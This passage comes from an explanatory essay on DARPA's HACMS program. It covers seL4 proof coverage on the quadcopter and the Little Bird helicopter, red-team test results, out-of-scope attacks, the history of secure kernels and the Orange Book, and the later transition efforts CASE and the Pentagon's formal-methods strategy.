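It is also unclear how much of seL4's proof applied to the kernels on board. Both aircraft ran Linux as a guest on seL4, which requires a version of the kernel that can host other operating systems. In 2018, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* listed the full set of theorems only for the ordinary version on 32-bit Arm, and only functional correctness for the version that hosts guests. The integrity theorem, which would confine an attacker inside Linux, therefore did not formally cover the quadcopter's kernel. The Little Bird's original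 mission computer had an x86 processor, and the article lists no proof for x86. If Boeing kept that processor, as seems likely, the helicopter's kernel had no machine-checked proof at the time. The versions share much of their code, so the existing proofs were still good evidence about the kernels on both aircraft.

A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could open a path that the design forbids. Writing the configuration by hand would be risky, so the team used a tool called Trusted Build to generate it from the AADL model, along with the schedule and the code that carries messages between components. On seL4, the team could also use CAmkES, a platform that lets engineers describe a system as components and connectors instead of kernel objects.

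CAmkES generates proofs along with its code. One proof shows that the capabilities it hands out permit only the connections in the engineers' description. Another shows that a remote procedure call, in which one component calls a function in another, has the same effect as calling the function directly. By 2018 the group had completed the second kind of proof for only one type of remote call, and not for shared memory or signals.

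Most of Trusted Build was unverified. The team verified the code for passing messages on seL4, but an error elsewhere in the tool could have produced an aircraft that differed from its model. A successor tool, HAMR, has a proof that its output corresponds to the AADL model, according to Collins Aerospace's *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (2020).

### Retrofitting the Little Bird

The quadcopter team could replace almost everything, but Boeing could not rewrite all the software on its Little Bird helicopter, and few owners of existing systems could rewrite all of theirs. HACMS therefore used a cyber-retrofit, which puts the old parts of a system into isolated compartments and rebuilds only the critical parts. The name comes from the seismic retrofit, in which engineers strengthen an old building against earthquakes. The Little Bird's mission software was a single large program on Linux, and *Formally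 Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of how Boeing changed it in four steps.

Boeing put the whole program, together with its Linux system, into a single virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine imitates a computer in software, so the old program could run largely as before. This did not improve security, because an attacker who broke into the program still controlled all of it, but the program now ran on a kernel that could separate its parts.

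The engineers then split the program into several virtual machines along its existing internal boundaries. One virtual machine communicated with the ground station and another used the camera for navigation. Both needed the network, so a small separate component managed it for them. The connections between the parts had to be as narrow as possible because an attacker could try to use any of them. Splitting the program further would have strengthened the isolation, but it would have taken more engineering work and slowed communication.

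Next, Boeing rebuilt the most critical software, which comprised the communications, cryptography and mission manager, as Ivory programs. These ran directly on seL4, so commands no longer passed through Linux. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine because rewriting it would have been a lot of work for little gain in security.

Finally, the engineers argued for the security of the whole system by considering what an attacker could do from each part. They expected the camera's Linux system to have vulnerabilities, and nobody tried to verify it. An attacker who controlled it could not get out of its virtual machine, but could send false data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. The network component was written in ordinary C and was also unverified. An attacker who controlled it could alter or inject packets, but could not produce a command that passed authentication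 without the key. The Ivory components would not crash or corrupt memory, though nobody had proved that they did everything they should. The argument also assumed that the cryptography was sound and correctly implemented.

People made this last argument by reading and reasoning, without a proof assistant. There were theorems about the kernel and parts of the generated configuration, but no theorem linked them to show that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer on the running aircraft. Fisher and colleagues write that the Air Team proved that the quadcopter drops every unauthenticated or malformed message. Since the tools gave no overall proof of system security, this result is best read as a proof about the design, which holds for the real aircraft if its components and build tool behave as the design says.

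Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, with some help from the researchers. Some of these engineers came from the company's defense business rather than its research arm. This is probably the best evidence in HACMS that people who are not experts in formal verification can use its products, although the inventors of the tools were available to help them.

Published accounts differ on when the first step happened. The contractors say that Boeing put the mission software on seL4 in Phase 1, while the program managers describe seL4 and its partitions under Phase 2. Trustworthy Systems' list of milestones largely reconciles the two accounts. seL4 was running a virtual machine on the Little Bird's hardware by March 2014, about when Phase 1 ended, and the helicopter first flew with it in July 2015, near the end of Phase 2. So a Phase 1 test of the Little Bird would at most have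 run the old software in a single virtual machine, which adds no security.

Boeing turned to the flight computer in Phase 3. It had already moved the flight software to VxWorks, which doubled the code to about 40,000 lines. The engineers now rewrote the input and output code and the outer control loops, which decide where the aircraft should go, in Ivory. By the end, the new technology made up most but not all of the Little Bird's software.

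### The geofence

Authentication blocks commands from unauthorized senders, but it does not protect against bugs in trusted software or malware already present when that software is installed. In Phase 3 the Air Team therefore gave both aircraft a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the vehicle inside a set area. This is a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor checks a controller that need not be trusted and takes over when the system nears a limit.

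The monitor can be far simpler than the software it checks. A mission manager has to plan a good route, while a geofence needs only the aircraft's position, the boundary's location and the distance the aircraft needs to stop or turn. An aircraft that flies at 20 meters per second and can slow by 2 meters per second each second needs 100 meters to stop, so its monitor must act at least that far from the boundary.

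The Little Bird also received a module that determines whether the aircraft is on the ground. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved this module and the helicopter's geofence functionally correct, a stronger result than the memory safety that Ivory provides. They also report that seL4 protected both from tampering. But the geofence relies on position readings, so if an attacker feeds it false GPS signals, the helicopter can cross the real boundary even though the geofence meets its specification.

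## What did the attack tests show, and what did they leave untested?

HACMS paid a red team to attack each vehicle before anyone rebuilt it, and again at the end of each phase. Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, led the team, and a subcontractor, Assured Information Security, made most of the break-in attempts. The testers had all the documentation and source code. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they took part in design meetings.

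According to Draper Laboratory, the testers first learned how a vehicle normally behaved. They then sketched how they would have designed it and guessed where engineers short of time might have cut corners. They started taking the system apart at those points and used what they found to choose their next attacks.

The main tests and demonstrations on the two aircraft were these:

| When | Target | What the attackers had | Time | Result |
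|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of program | Original quadcopter and Little Bird | Documents and source code | Six weeks | Took control of both |
| End of Phase 1 | Rebuilt quadcopter | The same | Six weeks | No break-in |
| End of Phase 2 | Both rebuilt aircraft | The same, plus root access to Linux | Six weeks | No remote break-in and no escape from Linux |
| February 2017 | Little Bird in flight | Rogue camera software and an infected USB device | A demonstration | Some subsystems compromised, flight unaffected |
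| August 2021 | Quadcopter, unable to fly | Control of the camera software | Not reported | Nobody took control |

### Before and after the rebuild

The testers easily took over the original quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, ordered it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the aircraft themselves. They broke into the Little Bird's systems in less than an hour. Cofer and colleagues blame configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the testers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

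Sixteen months into the program, the Air Team handed over its rebuilt quadcopter. Testers tried for six weeks to disrupt it by radio and failed. Fisher and colleagues report that a penetration tester at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". This was an informed impression, since nobody had tested the world's other drones in the same way.

The Phase 2 test was much harsher. The testers had root access, meaning full administrator rights, to the Linux system that ran the camera software. This simulated an attacker who had already broken into the weakest part of the aircraft and could run any program there. In one test, they attacked the quadcopter from inside during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying normally. In six weeks, they found no way out of the Linux partition on either aircraft.

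The isolation held when the red team attacked the actual kernel, with its configuration and drivers. This result matters more because seL4's integrity theorem did not formally cover the kernels on these aircraft.

The red team checked that the vehicles still did their jobs, because an aircraft that ignored every command would also be hard to hijack. When the Little Bird flew with HACMS software at the end of Phase 2, its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

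In February 2017 Boeing flew the helicopter near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while it was under cyberattack. In one attack, a compromised maintenance device was plugged into the USB socket that normally held the data-logging drive. The device carried a virus designed to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission software and disable the camera. In the other attack, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Neither attack achieved its aim against the final software, and the pilot never touched the controls.

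The team staged a similar demonstration with the quadcopter. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the attackers entered through an unprotected Wi-Fi link and exploited a memory flaw in the onboard software. They took over an unsecured version of the aircraft, while the rebuilt version completed its mission under the same attacks. Both demonstrations used attacks prepared in advance. They provide good evidence about those attacks, but less evidence about unknown flaws than six weeks of open-ended searching does.

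### The red team's final verdict

Draper Laboratory concluded in September 2017 that the final vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen" even in hardened systems already in service. The red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it tested in the last phase.

Cofer and colleagues quote this passage but not the next paragraph, where Draper Laboratory reports that for nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles' communications security, the testers found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. Draper does not blame the HACMS tools, none of which was claimed to prove that the cryptography was secure. The program had decided early on to leave many aspects of communications security out of scope.

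That was a major omission, because the argument for the aircraft's security depends on its ability to tell its operator's commands from everyone else's, and a sound encryption algorithm is not enough to ensure this. In a replay attack, for example, an attacker records a genuine command and transmits it again later. The copy can pass the authentication check because the original did. The red team found such an attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software.

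The red team also found cases in which the specification was wrong. One of the air vehicles violated its geofence, and the testers found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the designers had modeled its braking badly. A vehicle moving at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Suppose the designers assume that a vehicle moving at 6 meters per second can slow by 6 meters per second each second, so that it needs 3 meters to stop. If it actually slows by only 3 meters per second each second, it needs 6 meters, and a controller proven to brake 3 meters before every obstacle would still hit them.

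A third group of problems came from people misunderstanding the tools. Users who were not experts in formal verification could not always tell what a tool had verified, and so might believe a system had guarantees it lacked.

These findings are hard to reconcile with what the builders and managers wrote. Fisher says the red team could never disrupt the rebuilt vehicles after the first assessment. Cofer and colleagues say the team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. Perhaps they counted only flaws that were in scope, or perhaps the communications flaws were mainly in the ground vehicles. Draper Laboratory's public summary does not specify which vehicles had which flaws and leaves the details to a separate assessment report, but it does place the geofence violation on an aircraft. Where the accounts conflict, the red team's deserves more weight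 because the team ran the tests and had not built the vehicles.

### The "unhackable" drone

On August 6, 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to try to take it over, but nobody succeeded. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* called the software "hack-proof" and "unhackable". Gernot Heiser's *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (2021), an announcement to the kernel's users, said seL4 had defeated the hackers "comprehensively".

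The event was a much weaker test than those during the program. Neither account gives the number of people who tried, their skill or the time they had. The organizers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, partly to comply with safety regulations. The hackers could do what they liked to the camera software, including crashing its virtual machine, but could not reach the flight controls from there. This result agrees with the one from Phase 2 and adds a little evidence for it.

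The red team reported critical vulnerabilities in the final HACMS vehicles four years before the "unhackable" claim, so that claim is wrong. The builders never said the software was that secure. Their final report to the sponsor, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017), describes it only as provably secure against "many classes of cyber-attack".

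### Attacks that were out of scope

Apart from much of communications security, HACMS set aside four kinds of attack:

- **Physical access.** A remote attack can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area, whereas a physical attack on the same scale takes far more resources. The infected USB device in 2017 was a partial exception, since someone has to plug it in.
- **Hardware flaws.** The program left these out to keep the work manageable.
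- **Jamming.** Besides drowning out the radio link, an attacker can flood the receiver with well-formed messages, which take up its time even if they all fail authentication.
- **Stolen credentials.** If an attacker takes over an authorized user's identity, Cofer and colleagues write, there is no straightforward remedy.

The last exclusion follows from the team's rule that an authorized user may order anything, even the aircraft's destruction. The aircraft must accept or reject a command based on who sent it and whether it is well formed, regardless of what it would do. Even a harmless order to turn the camera is illegitimate if it comes from someone unauthorized.

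The rule also made the engineering easier, because it is simple to state in logic that a message has passed an authentication check. It is much harder to specify when an order is a bad idea, since that depends on the mission, the terrain and what the operator knows. But the rule leaves the aircraft with almost no protection against an operator who is malicious, mistaken or an impostor. The geofence added in Phase 3 limits where the aircraft can go, but not what it does inside the boundary.

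Amorim and colleagues examined this gap in 2025 by studying "stealthy" attacks, which harm an aircraft using commands that its protocol allows. Their examples come from MAVLink, a protocol with more than 300 commands, and from ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots that support it.

ArduPilot's documentation says, for instance, that a drone should not open its parachute while climbing, but earlier researchers had found that the software did not enforce this. An attacker who can send commands can therefore open the parachute during a climb. PX4 limits how fast the aircraft can pitch its nose up or down, but the ground station can raise that limit to 1,800 degrees per second. When certain other settings were high, raising it from the default of 220 to 221 was enough to cause a crash. Waypoints left over from a failed upload can also make a drone fly part of an old mission.

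The remedy is a monitor called DATUM, which checks every command before the autopilot receives it. It can block a command to open the parachute during a climb, or one that sets a pitch limit that is unsafe given the other settings. seL4 keeps the monitor and the autopilot separate from the networking software, so an attacker who has broken into that software cannot send the autopilot commands that bypass the monitor.

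The monitor detected all three attacks, but only in simulation. With PX4, the average message delay rose from about 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds. Nearly all of the increase came from the isolation, which the team thinks it could make faster. The monitor added only about a quarter of a millisecond.

The study identifies a gap in the HACMS threat model but does not show that anyone could have brought down the HACMS quadcopter this way, because that aircraft ran different software and accepted a fairly small set of messages. A monitor also doesn't resolve the dilemma behind the authorized-user rule, since a check strict enough to stop a saboteur could also stop a skilled pilot with a good reason to break the rules. Amorim and colleagues note that such a pilot might break the parachute rules on purpose to slow a drone that is about to hit something.

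### How strong is the evidence?

The six-week tests were good for the attacks they covered. Professionals attacked the same kinds of aircraft before and after the rebuild. They knew more about the systems than almost any real attacker would, and in Phase 2 they started with access inside the system.

Still, a system can contain a flaw that testers failed to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a rebuilt aircraft has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that lets a remote attacker in, and that a six-week test would find such a flaw 60% of the time. After a test that finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A second clean test would lower it to about 14%, but only if the second team still had a 60% chance of finding a flaw that the first team had missed. HACMS used the same red team throughout, and the builders fixed what it found. The final vehicles were therefore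 hardened against one group's methods, and a different group might have found flaws that this one missed.

The number of systems was also small. Carnegie Mellon University says it used its tools on five platforms in the program: the quadcopter, the Little Bird, a ground robot, an American-built car and a self-driving military truck.

The tests' biggest weakness is the lack of a control group. The original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, and any competent team asked to secure it would have fixed that first. Part of the improvement must have come from simply working on security with an $18 million budget for the air project. To measure what formal verification added, DARPA would have had to give a second team the same money and time to rebuild the same aircraft using ordinary good practice, such as standard encryption, careful code review and a commercial system for running virtual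 machines. The red team could then have attacked both aircraft.

A video that DARPA showed at DEF CON comes a little closer to such a comparison. In it, attackers break into the camera of a conventionally built quadcopter that encrypts its commands, then overwrite the encryption keys and fly the aircraft away. Encryption alone did not protect the aircraft. Isolating the camera would have stopped the attackers, but an unverified system might have isolated it just as well against that attack.

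The best evidence from the red team's tests that formal verification itself made a difference is a rough comparison between verified and unverified parts of the vehicles. The HACMS teams also rebuilt the vehicles' communications security, but without proving it secure, and it still had critical flaws at the end. The verified components had none of the memory and isolation failures that verification was meant to prevent. The comparison is rough because communications security was largely out of scope and probably got less effort.

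## Did defense money create verified software?

The Australian team finished proving seL4 correct three years before HACMS began, so DARPA's program did not create the kernel it relied on most. Defense money might still have led to seL4 indirectly. US military and intelligence agencies had been funding attempts to build a provably secure kernel since the early 1970s, and if seL4 grew out of those attempts, the military could fairly claim to have founded the field.

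### The Air Force's problem

In the 1960s, computers began to serve several people at once from separate terminals. This saved money, but it put one user's secrets in the same memory as another user's programs. The Air Force's airlift command carried mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to keep records of both on one computer that people without clearances could also use. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, traces much of the research that followed to this request and a similar one from an Air Force computer center in the Pentagon.

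In 1972 an Air Force panel under the consultant James Anderson reported that no existing system could do this safely. Testers who tried to get around a system's controls had always succeeded. As MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), the panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research program. The central idea was a security kernel, a small piece of software that would make every decision about access. Engineers could examine the kernel completely and worry much less about the rest of the operating system, which is also the reasoning behind seL4. A demonstration kernel that the research organization MITRE wrote for the Air Force had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

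A proof also needs a specification. Between 1972 and 1976 the Air Force paid for work at MITRE in which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula defined security mathematically. Their model assigns a level *L*, such as unclassified, secret or top secret, to every subject (a user or a running program) and every object (such as a file). It has two main rules:

- a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*);
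- a subject may read *o*₁ and write to *o*₂ at the same time only if *L*(*o*₂) ≥ *L*(*o*₁).

The second rule guards against Trojan horses by forbidding programs to copy secret data into unclassified files. Without it, someone with a secret clearance could run a program that does its advertised job but also makes such a copy. An uncleared user could then read the secret without anyone opening a file above their clearance.

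Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every step respects the rules, the system stays secure. The seL4 team later proved its invariants by the same kind of induction. In 1979 Roger Schell, the officer who had commissioned the Anderson panel, told Air Force readers that a kernel design following such a model was "penetration-proof".

That was too optimistic. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a system that responds to any request by lowering every security level to the lowest one. Both rules then hold because all the levels are equal, so the theorem applies, but anyone can read anything. Specialists disagreed about whether this example refuted the model.

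Real systems also needed exceptions. A program that manages printing has to read top-secret files and also write to the queue for an unclassified printer, which breaks the second rule. Designers had to exempt such programs and justify each exemption separately. They also could not close every indirect route. If the system blocks writing to a file while someone is reading it, a top-secret program can signal to an uncleared one, one bit at a time, by either reading an unclassified file or leaving it alone. Engineers in the 1970s found that they could slow such "covert channels" but not remove them all. The timing gap in seL4's confidentiality proof is a similar problem.

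### Unfinished proofs

Several agencies paid for kernels and operating systems that were meant to come with proofs. The main projects were these:

| Project | Builder | Sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSOS, a complete operating system | SRI International | NSA | A 400-page formal specification, but little proof about the code |
| Data Secure Unix | University of California, Los Angeles | DARPA | Proof of 35–40% of the kernel, never completed |
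| KSOS, a secure version of Unix | Ford Aerospace | DARPA | An attempted proof of the design |
| Autodin II, a military network | Western Union and partners | Department of Defense | Cancelled in 1982 after long delays |
| SCOMP, a secure minicomputer | Honeywell | DARPA and others | A proof of the design by 1985 |

PSOS stood for Provably Secure Operating System, but SRI's own 1980 report suggested that "potentially secure" would be more accurate. On Autodin II, the parties went to court over what "formal specification" meant. For KSOS, a program generated theorems from the system's interface specification and the Bell–LaPadula rules, and SRI tried to prove them with Robert Boyer and J Moore's theorem prover. jbn (1985) judged the exercise "interesting but not too useful in practice" in *Unix (In)Security*, a post on the Usenet discussion network.

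Immature tools were part of the trouble, though perhaps a smaller part than one might expect. One of the few completed code proofs covered the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. Specialists on that project verified two to six lines per working day. At that rate, with 220 working days a year, a 10,000-line kernel would take between 8 and 23 person-years. seL4 took 20 person-years, and Fisher and colleagues assign 11 of those to the proof itself and the rest to tools. That works out to about two lines a day overall, or about four counting only the proof.

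This comparison makes the older tools look better than they were, because kernels are harder to verify than most programs and verification effort grows faster than program length. Probably fewer than 200 people could do the work, too. Still, a defense budget in the 1980s may have been enough to fund a code proof of a very small kernel, if a sponsor had been willing to wait.

Schell persuaded the Air Force, DARPA and Honeywell to share the cost of rebuilding Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT, around a security kernel. According to Lipner, some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. The sponsors were not willing to wait, and the funding collapsed in 1976, when the redesign had barely started.

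### The Orange Book

By the end of the 1970s the Pentagon was trying a different approach. Stephen Walker, who had managed DARPA's computer security research, wanted companies to build secure products for general sale and the government to grade them. In 1983 a new evaluation center at the NSA published the grading scheme, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which became known as the Orange Book. The center revised it in 1985.

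The table shows the classes in simplified form, with the number of evaluations completed in each, from Lipner's figures. The numbers include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may see their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no old data left in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels and rules that users cannot override | 28 |
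| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, with an approved tool, that the design fits the model | 4 |

Even the Orange Book's class A1 required no proof about the code. Drafts had a higher class, A2, for products whose source code was also verified, but the published version reduced it to a speculative section on what might follow A1. The seL4 proof is broadly what A2 would have required. The Pentagon had therefore described the goal by 1982 but left it out of the standard because few people thought it practical.

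Boyer and Moore called a proof of the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof", since the running program might not follow the design. Peter Neumann of SRI defended design proofs, arguing that code proofs are irrelevant if the specification is wrong. He added that by the time anyone finishes proving a commercial product, the vendor is selling a version several releases newer.

The seL4 team found access-control flaws in its own specification, which supports Neumann's first point. The team found a way around the difficulty in his second. In *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, Andronick (2019) describes a process that keeps the code consistent with more than a million lines of proof. A change to verified code that breaks a proof has to wait until someone repairs the proof.

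Few government customers bought high-assurance systems, although the Orange Book's planners had expected vendors to start at C2, move up to B1 and then build such systems to meet government demand. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company dropped the formal proofs. Agencies wrote strict security requirements into their requests for proposals and later waived them.

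MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took years, so highly rated products were expensive and out of date when they went on sale. Buyers chose cheaper, newer ones, and the low sales made each copy of the highly rated products cost even more.

Civilian buyers did not make up the difference, because the upper evaluation classes addressed a military problem. Banks worried more about unauthorized changes to data than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances to enforce. Defense money had therefore gone mainly into proofs of confidentiality, which few others wanted. HACMS also had a greater need to prevent unauthorized changes, because camera software on an aircraft is more dangerous if it can alter flight commands than if it can only read them.

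Government controls also held the tools back. Export rules classified some theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment. The evaluation center made developers convert their tools to run on Multics just as users were moving to stand-alone machines. Walker, whose policy had led to the center's creation, later complained that officials had "submerged" the technology without advancing it. DARPA avoided this mistake in HACMS by keeping much of the work open.

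In 2017, Fisher and her co-authors hoped for a virtuous cycle in which military contracts would lead to civilian products. The Orange Book had attempted something similar, and Lipner concludes that the attempt did more harm than good. The government was too small a customer to change how vendors built software, and researchers spent years on formal models of secrecy that hardly anyone used. Lipner took part in much of this history and is not neutral, but is criticizing work that Lipner helped start.

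### DEC's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX computers, aiming for an A1 rating. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, so it would have run ordinary operating systems in separate compartments, much as seL4 did on the Little Bird.

DEC conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. The engineers kept the development machine off the company's network, in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, to prevent anyone from planting a back door. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, several times the size of seL4. Its top-level formal specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but nobody completed it. Outside customers began full field tests in late 1989. The tests went well, and the engineers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but DEC cancelled it in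 1990 without selling a copy.

Lipner, the manager responsible, gave Pottinger the reasons in 1993. The market was too small to repay the cost. The delay had made matters worse, because the VAX models the team had designed the kernel for were by then slow and expensive compared with DEC's newest ones, and many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations. To save time, the team had also left out support for Ethernet networks, and prospective users objected. DEC could have fixed these problems, but it did not expect to recover the extra cost. Export controls would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies.

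Some of the engineers thought there were enough potential users, but Honeywell's experience with SCOMP suggests Lipner was right about demand. None of these reasons implies the proofs were impossible, although the unfinished specification shows they were falling behind the code. The work kept some technical value. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from it on access control, layering, minimization and the verification of assurance.

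### Where seL4 and CompCert came from

The two results that persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS came from public research institutes outside the United States. seL4 began in 2004 at NICTA, a research center funded mainly by the Australian government. According to seL4's *History*, Gernot Heiser and Kevin Elphinstone, who had been experimenting with microkernel designs, began working with Gerwin Klein, who led the verification. They aimed for a verified kernel no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time.

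The seL4 team built on L4, a kernel that Jochen Liedtke had demonstrated in 1993. L4 passed messages between programs 10 to 20 times faster than other microkernels of its day. The team kept a count of "sorries", the Isabelle term for theorems that have been stated but not yet fully proved. The count reached zero on July 29, 2009.

That history names no defense sponsor for the original proof, and neither does *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020). But neither account breaks down NICTA's budget, so a small defense contribution remains possible. The funding of the later security proofs is harder to determine. The integrity proof appeared in 2011, before HACMS. The confidentiality and machine-code proofs appeared in May and June 2013, less than a year after HACMS began, so the researchers had probably started both before the program could affect their plans.

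CompCert came from INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science, where Xavier Leroy built the compiler and its proof in about three person-years. Fisher and colleagues mention no military sponsor for it. CompCert compiles the subset of C that the aviation industry uses, and by 2017 people were working to get it through the certification process for flight software. It fits MacKenzie and Pottinger's 1997 observation that leadership in formal verification was passing from military security to safety-critical systems, where Europe was much stronger.

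### Originator, patron or adopter?

The case that defense originated the field is strongest for its concepts. The Air Force's program popularized the idea of putting all security decisions in a kernel small enough to analyze completely. Non-interference, which the seL4 team used to define confidentiality, came from Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer at SRI, where government security agencies had supported research on formal techniques in the 1970s. MacKenzie and Pottinger consider security the leading early application of formal verification, especially in the United States.

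But the military did not invent program proof. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a method for reasoning about programs in 1969, and by 1972 academic computer scientists were already putting much effort into it. Defense agencies took up program proof because it seemed to offer certainty. The seL4 proofs are in Isabelle/HOL and the CompCert proofs are in Coq. Both tools came out of European research, and neither was among those the NSA's center had endorsed. No one can know whether the seL4 team would have arrived at the same design without the American work of the 1970s. The older projects probably helped by defining the problem, but they left no verified kernel to build on.

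It is even harder to describe defense as a patient funder. The agencies let the Multics project collapse, left code proof out of the Orange Book, and by 1987 had made C2 the standard for systems handling national security information. Design proofs were no more common in the mid-1990s than a decade earlier. seL4 needed five years of steady work, which took place at a public research center. DARPA's support became more sustained with HACMS, and its later small-business grants paid for software around seL4, but the hardest proof was already done.

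Defense has a much better claim to having adopted and integrated verified software than to having created it. HACMS paid for the integration tools, the real vehicles and the professional attackers. Work also began during the program on a proof of seL4 for Intel's 64-bit processors, the first move beyond 32-bit Arm, but it was not finished in time for the final flights. Heiser and colleagues date its completion to 2018, a year after HACMS ended.

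HACMS may have mattered most for seL4's later development and adoption. Andronick, a leading member of the seL4 team, says it had more impact than any other effort to move the kernel into industry. The researchers also learned from such projects what users still needed, including protection against timing channels and support for multiple processor cores. The program's effect on adoption is hard to isolate because the team made seL4 open source in July 2014, midway through HACMS, replacing a proprietary license that had put users off.

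Still, it is hard to name a civilian customer that would have paid for the same work in 2012. Companies had already widely deployed other L4 kernels without proof of correctness. Hoare had once expected fear of lawsuits over faulty software to push companies toward verification, but a company could always defend itself by showing that it had followed usual practice. Without DARPA, seL4 would still have existed, but it would probably have taken longer to come into use outside the laboratory.

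## What became of the HACMS results after 2017?

The HACMS managers hoped for a virtuous cycle in which military demand for proofs would build contractors' skills, which would then carry over to civilian products such as pacemakers. Only the growth in contractors' skills has clearly begun. US contractors have better tools and more practice than in 2017, but no general rule requires them to prove anything. seL4 runs in some civilian products, but their makers do not appear to have adopted it through military contracts.

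### Studies without a requirement

In its last phase, HACMS paid for several transition studies, each with an existing military program. Fisher and colleagues list studies on small ground robots, kits that make military transport vehicles drive themselves, operators' screens for shipboard control systems, networked weapons, and satellites. Every study produced a report on which HACMS tools could help, but only some went on to try the tools on part of the system.

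In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, Congress also directed the Defense Department to study the methods and tools that came out of HACMS and similar programs. Fisher attributes this clause, which names HACMS, to the program's success. The clause put no obligation on contractors.

In its report on the fiscal 2026 defense bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee told the Defense Department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production. Forrest Shull, who directs the Pentagon's work on advanced computing and software, presented a draft in May 2026. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, lists four obstacles: there are too few experts, the tools are hard to fit into ordinary development, people believe that proofs cost too much and take too long, and there is an "absence of clear guidance that recognizes and incentivizes adoption". Shull would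 be unlikely to list the last obstacle if a department-wide rule already required proofs, although individual contracts might still require them.

Existing purchasing rules may even make proofs harder. More than 80 programs have adopted a newer software purchasing policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year. This strengthens Peter Neumann's old objection that products change faster than anyone can prove them correct. Shull's draft therefore favors tools that can run in the automated checks on every code change. It also proposes five levels that a program can reach one at a time. The right-hand column below gives a rough HACMS counterpart for each level.

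| Level | What the contractor delivers | Rough counterpart in HACMS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the architecture | The AADL model that Tower generated |
| 2 | Descriptions of every valid input at every interface | Checks that reject malformed messages |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety | The flight code in Ivory |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties | AGREE's proofs about the design |
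| 5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats | seL4 |

A contract could name any of these as a deliverable, and the lower levels need few or no proof experts. But the proposal was still open for comment in May 2026, and Shull's slides are labeled "pre-decisional".

Shull also reports that the technology chiefs of defense companies who attended round tables in 2024 and 2025 all supported stronger standards for cyber resilience, though saying so didn't commit them to anything. Agencies waived such requirements in the Orange Book years, so the real test will be whether they enforce the new standards when proofs are making a program late.

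### CASE and PROVERS

DARPA had more success with the contractors' skills, which it pursued through two successor programs. The first, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to make the HACMS approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental" (Cofer, 2022, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE)*). CASE was meant for systems engineers who would not have the tools' inventors available to help.

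Collins Aerospace's *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (2019) makes the case for it. Companies usually look for security flaws by penetration testing late in development, when repairs are expensive. Security requirements also tend to specify what a system must *not* do, which testing cannot confirm.

Collins Aerospace, which had absorbed Rockwell Collins, led one CASE team. Trustworthy Systems' *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE)* names Adventium Labs, Kansas State University and the University of Kansas as the other partners. The team kept AADL, AGREE and Resolute from HACMS and added tools that generate security requirements and modify a design to make it more resilient. It also added ready-made components in CakeML, a language whose compiler has a correctness proof. In 2019 Galois and its spinout Tangram Flex won a separate $5 million CASE contract, according to Galois' *Creating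 an Assurance Model for Secure Embedded Systems*.

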